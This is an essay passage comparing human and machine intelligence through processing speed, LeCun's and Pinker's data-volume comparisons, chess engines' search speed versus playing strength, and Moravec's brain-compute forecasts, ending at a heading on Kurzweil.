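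The strongest evidence linking speed to intelligence comes from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Schubert (2017) recorded 122 people during reaction-time tasks and found that the speed of higher-order processing, which comes after the brain's first response to a signal, explained about 80% of the variance in general intelligence. That is far more than button-press times explain, though 122 people is a small sample for so large a claim. Schubert's interpretation is that more intelligent people send information more efficiently from frontal processes of attention and working memory to memory storage farther back. The result doesn't support the idea that their brains are faster overall. If Schubert is right, intelligence depends on how quickly particular results reach the part of the brain where they are used, which a total of bits or operations per second for the whole brain would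 not measure.

### Slower on the hard questions

Reaction-time tasks are so easy that people would make almost no mistakes if they took their time. Schirner and colleagues studied harder questions, using data from 1,176 young adults who had taken an untimed test of 24 pattern puzzles. Each puzzle required them to work out the hidden rules behind a figure. People with higher g were faster on two separate tests of processing speed, in line with the older findings, but they took longer on the puzzles. The correlation between g and the typical time for a correct answer was +0.50.

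High scorers may have taken longer on average only because they saw more of the hard puzzles, since the puzzles get harder as the test goes on and the test stops after five wrong answers in a row. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared times on each puzzle separately. Higher scorers gave correct answers faster on the first eight puzzles and more slowly on the other sixteen. Lucky guesses may explain some of the difference, as a low scorer's few correct answers to the hardest puzzles probably include some quick guesses. But guesses seem unlikely to explain all of it, since the reversal begins at the ninth puzzle.

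Schirner and colleagues suggest that a hard puzzle breaks down into smaller ones, and that a good solver has to remember the partial results and delay the final decision until all of them are available. They built computer models of 650 participants' brains and connected each to a simulated decision circuit. Depending on the signals it received, the circuit either decided quickly and made more errors or gathered evidence for longer and made fewer. They concede that theirs may be one of a great many mechanisms that fit the data, and the link between solving time and brain connectivity was weak for individuals, at 0.13. The finding about the puzzles doesn't depend on the model, and it is compatible with faster elementary steps, because a person can take each step more quickly and still take many more of them before answering.

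### Programs that beat people at IQ subtests

Even a perfect correlation between speed and intelligence among people might not apply to machines. Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argues this in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, an exchange on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. Pinker accepts that g is real and useful for studying differences between people, but considers it irrelevant to AI. IQ tests include recalling strings of digits and matching digits to symbols under a time limit. A few lines of code could do both far better than any human, and older AI programs also beat people at multiple-choice vocabulary, analogies and pattern puzzles. Pinker writes that if very high scores on such tests made a superintelligence, "it's been here since the 1970s".

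Pinker compares g to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with powerful engines also tend to have good sound systems, so one overall score summarises a car quite well. But the score doesn't explain how an engine works, and fitting a bigger engine won't improve the sound system. In people, memory for digits correlates with reasoning because the same brain does both, and whatever helps or harms that brain probably affects many abilities together. A program that only recalls digits has no other abilities for its memory to correlate with.

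The writer Sarah Constantin had argued against Pinker's position. She reasoned that g may measure something that still makes sense well beyond the human range, since it accounts for so much of the variation across very different tests and is also related to physical traits such as the thickness of the cortex. Aaronson also thinks that an intelligence far above the human level is a coherent idea, but he judges intelligence by understanding and insight rather than "mere memory or calculation speed". Even if Constantin is right about g, her argument may not support using speed to measure it, because the correlation between the two could break down outside the observed range.

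The relationship between reaction time and intelligence test scores in people can be badly misleading when applied to a computer program. Among Der and Deary's 30-year-olds, a reaction time one millisecond shorter on the four-choice test goes with a score about 0.06 points higher on the intelligence test. A simple program that reads the digit and selects the matching button could respond in one millisecond, 538 milliseconds faster than the average person. The straight line through the human data predicts that this program would score about 72 on the intelligence test, which has a maximum of 65, but it would actually score zero because it can't read the questions.

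The human data don't rule out a link between speed and ability among machines. A faster chip may well help a program that already has a workable method for the problem. Measuring how much it helps would require running the same program at different speeds and counting the problems it solves.

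## Bytes of experience: a young child compared with a language model

Some researchers compare people with machines by the total number of bytes each has taken in, instead of by speed. The best-known comparison comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. He argues that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model takes in from text, and that text alone will therefore not lead to human-level AI.

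### LeCun's calculation and how it changed

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, started from a child who has been awake for 16,000 hours by the age of four. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them, and LeCun assumed that each fibre carries about 10 bytes per second:

16,000 h × 3,600 s/h × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes/s ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

For the language model, LeCun took 10 trillion tokens (words and parts of words) at two bytes each, which makes 2 × 10¹³ bytes, or 20 terabytes. Someone reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read that much text, yet the child has received more than 50 times as many bytes. On these figures, the child has received more bytes than the model after 300 waking hours.

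In slides from September 2025, LeCun (2025) tripled the number of tokens, counted three bytes for each and cut the estimated rate of an optic nerve fibre to one byte per second, which removed most of that lead. He used the same figures in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University (LeCun, 2026).

| | March 2024 | September 2025 and April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of text | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
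| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 20 TB | 90 TB |
| Bytes per second per fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Child's visual data by age four | 1,150 TB | 115 TB |
| Child's total divided by model's | 58 | 1.3 |

The larger amount of text shrinks the ratio by a factor of 4.5, and the lower fibre rate shrinks it by another factor of ten. Both fibre rates have some support. Zheng and Meister's upper limit for the optic nerve is equivalent to 12.5 bytes per second for each fibre, close to LeCun's first figure, but they assume stimuli strong enough to make the fibres fire 50 times a second on average, with each spike carrying two bits. The estimate from guinea pig retinas that Xie and Alanwar cite is equivalent to 1.25 bytes per second, which is close to LeCun's second figure and probably closer to the rate in ordinary vision.

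A lead of 1.3 to 1 means little when estimates of one factor differ tenfold. The slides still conclude that the child has seen more data, but The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that at a conference in Paris in July 2026, LeCun said the two totals were about the same.

### What LeCun concludes about text

In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun concluded that people get most of their knowledge from observing the world and acting in it. A machine needs an internal model of the world to predict the effects of its actions. LeCun doubted that a machine could build this model by predicting words, because language has such low bandwidth that "there's just not enough information there".

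Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may contain more knowledge than a byte of video. LeCun replied that intelligence needs some grounding in reality, which could be a simulated one, and that a lot of thinking uses no words. For example, people can imagine how a bottle would look turned on its side. This is a reasonable argument, but it now depends on what kind of information text contains rather than on the number of bytes, and it would apply just as well if the child had received a tenth of the data.

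Learners with equal byte totals also have very different abilities. In his 2024 slides, LeCun listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things language models are not good for. In his 2026 slides, he instead asks why AI can write code and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear a dinner table. A four-year-old can't write code. If the child and the model have received about the same number of bytes, that number doesn't explain why each can do things the other can't.

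LeCun also has a commercial interest in the answer. In November 2025 he told Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, that he was leaving. His new company, AMI, develops models that learn from video and other sensors.

### Pinker's count of words

Steven Pinker made a comparison that supports the opposite conclusion in an essay published, with a reply, in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, needed half a trillion words of training text. Pinker equated this to about 10,000 years of continuous speech, which is correct at 95 words a minute, day and night. Children become fairly good at language in about three years.

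*AI Learning Efficiency* works out a generous ceiling for what a child hears by the age of four:

100 words/min × 60 min/h × 12 h/day × 365 days × 4 ≈ 105 million words

Few children hear anyone talk for twelve hours a day, so the real number of words is probably 10 to 100 times lower. Even with the upper limit for the child, GPT-3's training data had nearly 5,000 times as many words, and the training data of the model in LeCun's recent slides, at 20 trillion words, has 190,000 times as many.

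LeCun uses his figures to argue that language models have too little data of the right kind, while Pinker uses his to argue that they need far too much data to be a good theory of how people learn language. The two arguments are compatible because LeCun counts everything that reaches the eyes and Pinker counts only words. For example, a child who hears "zebra" while looking at one receives a single word and several million bytes of visual data.

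Pinker points out, though, that hearing children of deaf parents don't learn to speak from radio and television, despite all the words they hear there. Children also need someone to talk with and a situation that helps them work out what the words mean, so the effect of a given number of words depends heavily on how the child hears them.

### The total at the eye and the total in use

The child's total also depends on where one measures it. Zheng and Meister's rates for the eye and for behaviour, together with the guinea pig estimate, give these totals over 16,000 waking hours:

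| Where one measures | Bits per second | Total by age four | Compared with 90 TB of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones of one eye | 1.6 billion | 11,500 TB | 128 times as much |
| One optic nerve, upper limit | 100 million | 720 TB | 8 times as much |
| One optic nerve, guinea pig estimate | 10 million | 72 TB | 0.8 times as much |
| Information used in behaviour | 10 | 72 MB | about a millionth |

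At the upper limit for the optic nerve, the total is 57.6 million seconds × 100 million bits per second ÷ 8 = 720 terabytes. At ten bits per second, it is 72 megabytes, ten million times less. Anyone making the comparison can therefore put the child ahead by measuring at the eye, or the model ahead by measuring at the hands and mouth.

The last row is unfair to the child because it compares what the child uses with everything the model receives. Removing the predictable part of text also makes it smaller. At five letters a word and one bit a letter, 20 trillion words hold about 12.5 terabytes of information, and a trained model retains only part of that.

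Zheng and Meister extend the ten-bit rate to a whole life. A person who absorbed ten bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. (They describe this rate as a card-memory champion's, but the champion's 17.7 bits per second would give about 7 gigabytes.) The human genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes. The brain appears to have far more storage capacity, since 10¹⁴ connections between neurons at about 5 bits each could store some 50 terabytes.

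In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer had estimated a much lower total. He used experiments on how much people remember of what they read and see to estimate that they store about two bits per second. After allowing for forgetting, he concluded that an adult's memory holds around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

These totals would be too low if people learn a great deal from their surroundings without noticing. Zheng and Meister respond by citing the kittens raised among stripes and by arguing that the statistics of natural scenes are much the same in every part of the visual field, so the brain can learn them once and apply them everywhere. This argument doesn't account for what a child learns about particular faces, rooms and toys, or about what happens to a cup at the edge of a table.

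A learner may also have to take in far more data than it keeps. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to be biased so that it lands heads 51% of the time. Finding out which it is gives one bit of knowledge, but takes about 27,000 tosses to get right 95% of the time. Similarly, a child may need months of looking to learn a few bits about how objects behave. LeCun's terabytes and Landauer's megabytes could then both be correct, since LeCun's figure measures what the learner had to see and Landauer's measures what it remembers.

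### Redundancy

Much of what a child sees is repetitive. The bedroom wall looks the same this morning as it did last night, and most of a scene barely changes from one second to the next. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023), which compares a three-year-old with Meta's language model Llama 65B, argues that text is repetitive too, because people write about politics, food and sport every day.

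That is true, but the size of each reduction matters. Removing the predictable part of the text reduces LeCun's 90 terabytes to 12.5. The child's 115 terabytes would have to shrink by a factor of more than nine for the child to fall behind. Sound, at least, is easy to compress that much. Xie and Alanwar note that telephone networks compress a CD-quality signal by a factor of 30 to 150 and the speech stays intelligible. This kind of compression throws away detail, and nobody knows exactly which visual detail a child could do without. Still, a factor of nine seems modest for four years of seeing mostly familiar rooms, so the child would probably lose its lead at the optic nerve if we compared information instead of bytes.

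Losing that comparison might not matter much for learning. Random noise on a television screen has no redundancy, but a child would learn almost nothing from it. Repetition lets a learner notice that objects persist and that unsupported ones fall. Head-camera video shows that the youngest infants' views change especially slowly, which may make these regularities easier to learn.

Current methods have trouble exploiting this. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun concedes that learning by prediction has proved much harder with video than with text. A program can give a probability to every word that might come next, but not to every possible frame of a video. LeCun's preferred method therefore trains a network to ignore the details it can't predict and to predict only a summary of the scene. If that is the right approach, a good learner should discard most of the bytes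 in LeCun's total for the child.

### Children who cannot see

Blindness offers a natural test, because it removes most of a child's sensory data. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised this test in the comments on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, and put vision at over 99% of the data that reaches the brain. Older estimates, reproduced by Xie and Alanwar, give vision ten million bits per second, or about 89% of the total, touch one million, and hearing and smell 100,000 each. By the age of four, a child born blind would have received roughly 1 terabyte by Byrnes's estimate and 9 terabytes by the older ones. Both amounts are a tenth or less of the language model's text.

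Yet Byrnes wrote that people born blind are basically as smart and competent as sighted people, except where sight is directly relevant. According to Xie and Alanwar, they learn from language what animals look like, and their knowledge agrees with sighted people's on most points, though they learn colour least well.

This is strong evidence against using the number of bytes to measure what a child can learn. It is weaker evidence against LeCun's claim that intelligence needs grounding, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around and hears what happens when something falls. It also shows that language can supply a surprising amount of knowledge about a sense the learner has never had.

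### Training on more video, or on less text

If the amount of visual data explained the difference between children and machines, more video should close the gap. Orhan (2021), in *How much "human-like" visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, estimated that the algorithms of the time would need on the order of a million years of visual experience to match people at recognising objects in photographs, but warned that the estimate was quite sensitive.

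LeCun's *World Models* slides describe a later model from his line of research, V-JEPA 2, which was trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. V-JEPA 2 has learned some intuitive physics and can plan simple robot movements, but LeCun says in the same slides that robots don't come anywhere close to the intelligence of a house cat. A child also chooses where to look and what to pick up, which a model learning from recorded video can't do.

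Networks can also learn from child-sized samples of video to group similar objects without labels. Researchers have trained them on recordings from three infants who wore head cameras for an hour or two a week between the ages of 6 and 31 months.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the apparent difference between people and machines comes from unfair comparisons. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, but already knew many of the things they refer to from other experience. Prior knowledge also explains much of people's speed at new tasks. The essay cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise its objects. People took more than 20 minutes to finish the altered game, compared with under two minutes for the original.

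The essay also describes ways for models to learn more from less text. In 2025, Yang and colleagues had a model write new documents related to those in its training set. On question-answering tests, training on these documents gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given. In 2026, Lee and colleagues trained a language model on shifting patterns in a grid before training it on text. The patterns contain no words or facts, but about 160 million tokens of them prepared the model for language better than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text did, apparently because they trained it to work out hidden rules.

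These gains are far smaller than the gap in words. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that it isn't clear whether models have become much better at learning from limited data in recent years, because most of the improvement seems to come from more and better data. A reader of the LessWrong essay passed on another of Patel's arguments. According to a standard formula for how a model's errors fall as it grows, even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much text to reach the same level. A child needs thousands of times less. However, the formula describes current training methods, so a new method could follow a different one.

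Byrnes proposed a comparison in which a general learning algorithm and a teenager would have roughly equal experience. The algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then get 30 hours of driving practice. Byrnes was confident that no existing algorithm would learn to drive as a teenager does, because otherwise somebody would already have built self-driving cars that way. The essay's writer agreed that a few ideas are missing, but gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving experience.

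## Chess programs: positions searched per second and playing strength

For more than forty years, chess programmers have been testing what happens when the same problem solver runs faster, which reaction times and bytes of experience don't show. They can run a program at almost any speed, count the positions it examines and measure its ability by having it play. For a long time, speed also looked like the key to playing well. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recounts that early programmers tried to imitate human thinking, until the program Chess 4.5 showed in the late 1970s that fast hardware might get further. The top programs of the 1980s ran on supercomputers or purpose-built chess machines.

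### How a program searches

A chess program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's possible replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on. A move by one player is called a ply. These moves form a tree of possible games. A program that could follow every branch to the end would play perfectly. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, puts the number of possible chess positions at 10⁴⁷. At 200 million positions a second, a machine would need about 10³¹ years to examine them all.

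Shannon proposed in 1949 that a chess program should stop searching at a limited depth and estimate who is ahead. A formula called the evaluation function gives each position at that depth a score, usually in units of a pawn. The program then works backwards from these scores using a procedure called minimax, which assumes that the program will choose the move with the highest score on its turns and the opponent will choose the lowest on theirs.

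Alpha-beta pruning can let a chess program skip most of the positions it would otherwise search. If a move lets the opponent capture the queen for nothing, the program can reject the move without examining the opponent's other replies. Pruning saves nothing if the program examines the worst moves first, but according to Hsu, it allows a search roughly twice as deep if the program tends to examine the best moves first.

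### What extra speed buys

If every position has b legal moves, a search to a depth of d plies ends in about bᵈ positions. A program k times as fast can examine k times as many in the same time. The number of extra plies, x, follows from

bᵈ⁺ˣ = k · bᵈ, so x = log k / log b

With 35 moves per position, a thousandfold speed-up gives

log 1,000 / log 35 ≈ 1.9 plies

Ideal pruning reduces the number of positions to about the square root of bᵈ, which doubles the gain to 3.9 plies, so each extra ply requires about six times the speed. In practice the factor was about five, according to *a short history of computer chess*. The supercomputers of the 1970s examined 5,000 positions a second and searched seven plies ahead. Belle, a chess machine that Ken Thompson and a colleague built at Bell Laboratories, examined 180,000 a second. At a factor of five per ply, that increase should have added 2.2 plies,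 and Belle reached eight or nine.

Two extra plies may sound like a poor return on 36 times the speed, but what matters is how many more games they win. Chess players measure this with Elo ratings. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the score, counting a draw as half a point:

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A chess player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent is expected to score 64%, and one rated 400 points above is expected to score 91%. Elo ratings measure only differences in strength between players, so ratings from separate groups of players can be hard to compare. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* lists typical ratings of 800 for a beginner, 1500 for an average player and 2200 for a professional.

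According to a newsgroup discussion by Arsenault and Heinz (1999), Thompson pioneered the method of having Belle play copies of itself that searched to different depths. Belle at three plies scored 4 points out of 20 against Belle at four, a gap of about 240 Elo points. Thompson's rule of thumb was that doubling the speed added 100 Elo points. In a larger series, at depths from four to nine plies, the gains began to shrink above a rating of about 2000.

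Later engines gain less strength from each extra ply, but they need a smaller increase in speed to reach it because they skip most of the moves that look unpromising. In *Computer Chess Strength*, a discussion between the forum members jack512 and bob, bob says that an extra ply adds about 50 points and often less than doubles the search time. ChessBase's *The future is here* estimates that the engine Stockfish would search roughly eight moves less deeply if it ran 900 times slower. If a "move" there means a ply, each extra ply requires only about 2.3 times the speed. The formula with 35 moves therefore describes old programs much better than new ones.

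*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 essay on LessWrong, reports a more detailed test. Stockfish 8, the 2016 version of the engine, played against itself with half as much thinking time, and then the slower version played one that was slower still. In this table, each row has a sixteenth of the positions in the row above:

| Positions per move | Elo rating | Average loss per halving |
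|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 24 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 101 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 225 |

Gains from speed shrink within this range, but they don't stop. Part of the shrinkage is probably due to the nature of chess, since most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) notes that frequent draws compress the Elo scale at high levels. Two engines that almost never lose will have similar ratings even if one evaluates positions far more accurately. Extra speed might keep helping for longer on a problem without such a ceiling.

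The curve relating speed to strength also depends on the program. When the search doubled to about four million positions per move, Houdini 3 gained 79 points and Stockfish 8 gained 28. Hans Berliner compared the chess machine HiTech with LoTech, the same machine with most of its chess knowledge removed, and got drastically different curves. So speed predicts a single program's strength very well, but the prediction must be based on tests of that program.

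### Deep Blue and Kasparov

One of Hsu's original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. Deep Blue, which Hsu and colleagues built at IBM, used 480 custom chips to examine 200 million positions a second, about 1,100 times Belle's rate. In May 1997 it narrowly beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. At 100 points per doubling, a thousandfold speed-up should add about 1,000 points. Thompson put Belle at probably 2300, and Kasparov's rating was about 2850, so if Deep Blue was about as strong as Kasparov, the gain was perhaps 550 points. Six games are too few to rate Deep Blue precisely, but this again suggests that the returns from added speed had shrunk.

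Deep Blue also had more chess knowledge built in than Belle. In 1996, an earlier version was level with Kasparov after four games, but he then worked out its weaknesses and won the last two easily. Hsu concluded that "computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice". For the rematch, the team prioritized improving Deep Blue's chess knowledge over software work that could have made it two to four times faster. They also adjusted its evaluation function between games.

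At three minutes a move, Deep Blue examined about 36 billion positions before each decision. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told VentureBeat that a human grandmaster probably looks at about 100. By that estimate, Deep Blue needed some 360 million times as many positions to play about as well as Kasparov. Nobody has counted the positions a grandmaster considers, many of them perhaps unconsciously, but even if the number were a thousand times higher, Deep Blue would still have examined about 360,000 times as many.

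Whether a person or a computer plays better can also depend on how much time they have. A computer first beat a grandmaster in 1977, in a game with five minutes per player, but none did so at normal tournament speed until 1988. Viswanathan Anand, then the world's second-ranked player, lost to a PC program by 4.5 to 1.5 in fast games but beat the same program by 1.5 to 0.5 in slower ones. People evidently made good use of the extra time, even though the computer could examine far more positions in it.

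### AlphaZero and Stockfish

Unlike Deep Blue, DeepMind's program AlphaZero uses a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. The program uses these outputs to pick promising lines, searches those more deeply, and plays the move it has explored most. It started with only the rules of chess and learned from 44 million games against itself, which took nine hours on thousands of specialised chips.

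In 2017 AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8 at a minute a move. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, but AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Critics objected that the fixed minute per move put Stockfish at a disadvantage. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a longer match that DeepMind then ran, with three hours per player and 15 extra seconds for each move. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. It won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost six. The other 839 were draws, so the score amounts to a lead of only about 50 Elo points. But if positions per second measured strength, AlphaZero should have been far behind, because it searched at a thousandth of Stockfish's speed.

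DeepMind also gave Stockfish extra time. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018), AlphaZero was still clearly ahead when Stockfish had ten times as long and examined 10,000 times as many positions as AlphaZero. Stockfish began to outscore AlphaZero only when it had 30 times as long.

But AlphaZero spends far more computing on each position. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, put one pass through its network at 1.77 billion operations:

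60,000 positions/s × 1.77 billion operations ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁴ operations/s

Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores. If each core ran at three billion cycles a second and completed four operations per cycle, the total was

44 × 3 billion × 4 ≈ 5.3 × 10¹¹ operations/s

On this rough estimate, AlphaZero performed about 200 times as many operations as Stockfish. The operations aren't quite the same kind, since Stockfish 8 mostly works with whole numbers and simple logic. Still, the two counts rank the players in opposite orders:

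| Program | Positions per second | Operations per second | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 200 million | 8 × 10¹² | Narrowly beat Kasparov (about 2850) |
| Stockfish 8, 2018 match | 60 million | about 5 × 10¹¹ | About 3400 |
| AlphaZero, 2018 match | 60,000 | about 10¹⁴ | About 50 points above Stockfish 8 |

The fewer positions a program in this table examines, the better it plays. Operations don't give the right order either, because Deep Blue performed some 15 times as many as Stockfish 8 and was hundreds of points weaker. (Its figure comes from Hsu's estimate that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions for each position.)

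Which program plays better for a given amount of computing depends on how the computing is counted. AlphaZero wins easily if both programs search the same number of positions, and it also wins if they get the same time. If they got the same number of operations, Stockfish would have about 200 times as much time as AlphaZero. Stockfish would probably win, since it was already ahead with 30 times as much.

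### Playing without search

A program can play strong chess without looking ahead. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on positions from ten million human games. It learned to predict Stockfish 16's estimate of the chance of winning after each legal move. In a game, it rates each legal move once and plays the highest-rated one. It makes 20 to 30 evaluations per move, compared with Deep Blue's 36 billion.

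The largest version of the transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level there. Against other programs on the site, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign in lost positions where a program would play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. When the transformer's five best moves all looked almost certain to win, Stockfish chose among them, because the transformer tended to switch between winning plans without finishing the game.

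The transformer can play quickly because Stockfish had already done so much searching. Producing the training data took Stockfish the equivalent of 8,864 days, or about 24 years, on a single processor. A count of positions searched per second during play leaves out that searching.

The same study contains good evidence that search improves play. In a tournament among programs, AlphaZero's network had a rating of 1777 when it played the move to which it assigned the highest probability. With 400 simulated lines of play per move, its rating rose to 2470. The network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, rose from 2292 to 2858. Examining a few hundred positions therefore added between 550 and 700 points without any change to the networks.

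Counting operations doesn't rank the searchless programs reliably either. Monroe and Chalmers built a transformer that represents how the squares of a chessboard relate, so it can easily connect a bishop with distant squares on the same diagonal. It reached a rating of 2347 with 12.8 billion operations per move, while Ruoss and colleagues' largest model reached 2299 with 427 billion. Larger models played better within each design, but the difference between the designs outweighed a more than thirtyfold difference in operations.

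Search can also miss what a network detects immediately. In one game between Leela and Stockfish, Leela was losing but set up a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent can't break through. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated its position as seven pawns ahead, and its evaluation continued to show a win for more than 100 moves. The game ended in a draw. Monroe and Chalmers' network gave a 76% probability of a draw after evaluating the position once.

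### Hardware and software

Chess programs improved while computers became much faster, so it is hard to know how much of the progress came from hardware and how much from better algorithms. The computer scientist Rich Sutton has argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* that growth in computing matters far more for AI than clever algorithms do. But Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware in areas that included chess and Go programs, factoring large numbers and simulating physics, which puts hardware's share of the progress at about half to two-thirds.

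One way to separate the effects of hardware and software is to run a new program on an old computer. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 essay on LessWrong, estimated that Stockfish 8 would play at Kasparov's level on a 486, an ordinary PC processor from 1994. The 2021 essay used measured search speeds instead of general processor ratings, and estimated that a PC could have reached that level in 1997. PCs actually reached it in about 2006, so better software would have got them there almost a decade earlier.

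The difference is even larger when measured in positions searched. By the Stockfish 8 table, a rating of 2850 requires searching about 80,000 positions per move. Deep Blue searched that many in 0.4 milliseconds, but it took three minutes per move and so examined more than 400,000 times as many. This comparison treats engine and human ratings as one scale, which isn't exactly right. But even if Stockfish needed ten times as many positions to match Kasparov, better software would still have made almost all of Deep Blue's search unnecessary.

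The opposite test runs an old program on a new computer. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The old version needed 32 times as much computing to play as well as the new one, but a good desktop processor had become only eight times faster over the same period. That speed-up raised the old version's rating by 189 points. The whole gap between the versions was 379 points on independent rating lists and 631 in Stockfish's own tests, which exaggerate the difference because they match versions of one program against each other. Faster hardware therefore accounted for 50% or 30% of the gap, depending on which figure is used. The games lasted only about 30 seconds, and the share could be different in slower ones.

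The share of improvement in chess programs that is due to software rises with the number of years compared, because gains from speed shrink as a program gets faster. Running on a modern computer, Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games to a recent Stockfish, so more than twenty years of faster hardware did not come close to making up for its older software.

The contributions of hardware and algorithms also depend on each other. AlphaZero's method would have been useless on a PC from 1994, which might not have been able to run the network. Stockfish's developers test their changes in thousands of games, which also takes a lot of computing. Many better algorithms became possible only because computers had become faster, which supports part of Sutton's argument but doesn't justify using speed alone to predict how well a program plays.

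### Engines in 2026

Since the AlphaZero matches, Stockfish's developers have added a small neural network that evaluates positions fast enough to run inside a conventional search. Stockfish (2026) reports that version 19, released on 5 September, gains up to 44 points over version 18. The engine still dominates computer championships. Its developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela, a slower program of AlphaZero's type, so the strongest engine now combines fast search with evaluation learned from a slower program.

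In October 2026, researchers at Princeton presented Queen, a chess-playing language model with four billion parameters. It contains a network from Leela that reads the board, and the language model turns the network's output into a move and a written explanation. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), the chess network is rated 2987 by itself and Queen is rated 2697. Adding the language model therefore increased the number of operations per move and lowered the rating by 290 points. Without the chess network, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

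## Forecasting AI from the brain's operations per second

Faster computers had been raising chess programs' ratings for decades when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and some researchers thought they could also use the growth in speed to predict when AI would reach human level in general. Their method is to estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to do the brain's work, plot how many operations per second a fixed sum of money has bought over the years, and extend the curve. They forecast that human-level AI will arrive in the year the curve reaches their estimate for the brain.

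### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It picks out edges and movement in an image, and robot vision programs could already do much the same. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, assumed that each of the million fibres in the optic nerve reports an edge or a movement about ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each report:

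1,000,000 fibres × 10 reports/s × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions/s

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which makes it worth 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the weakest step, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per cubic millimetre as the retina. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the 1980s he scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The neuron counts in his 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give only 10¹².

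Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine a chess position, so Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second were equivalent to about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov applied his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody has measured that efficiency, and a third or a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. The answer also depends on the program. Stockfish 8 needs to examine only about 80,000 positions per move to match Kasparov's rating, or roughly four million operations per second at three minutes a move. By the same reasoning, Kasparov's efficiency would be one in 25 million.

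AI programs ran at about 500 million instructions per second in 1998. The estimate for the brain was 200,000 times higher, a gap of 17.6 doublings. Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, computers would close the gap in 2033, 2024 and 2016 respectively. He predicted that home computers would reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second before 2030, and that humanlike robots would become possible at about that time. He expected supercomputers to get there sooner, but doubted that anyone would dedicate a $20 million machine to imitating one person.

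### Kurzweil's steeper curve

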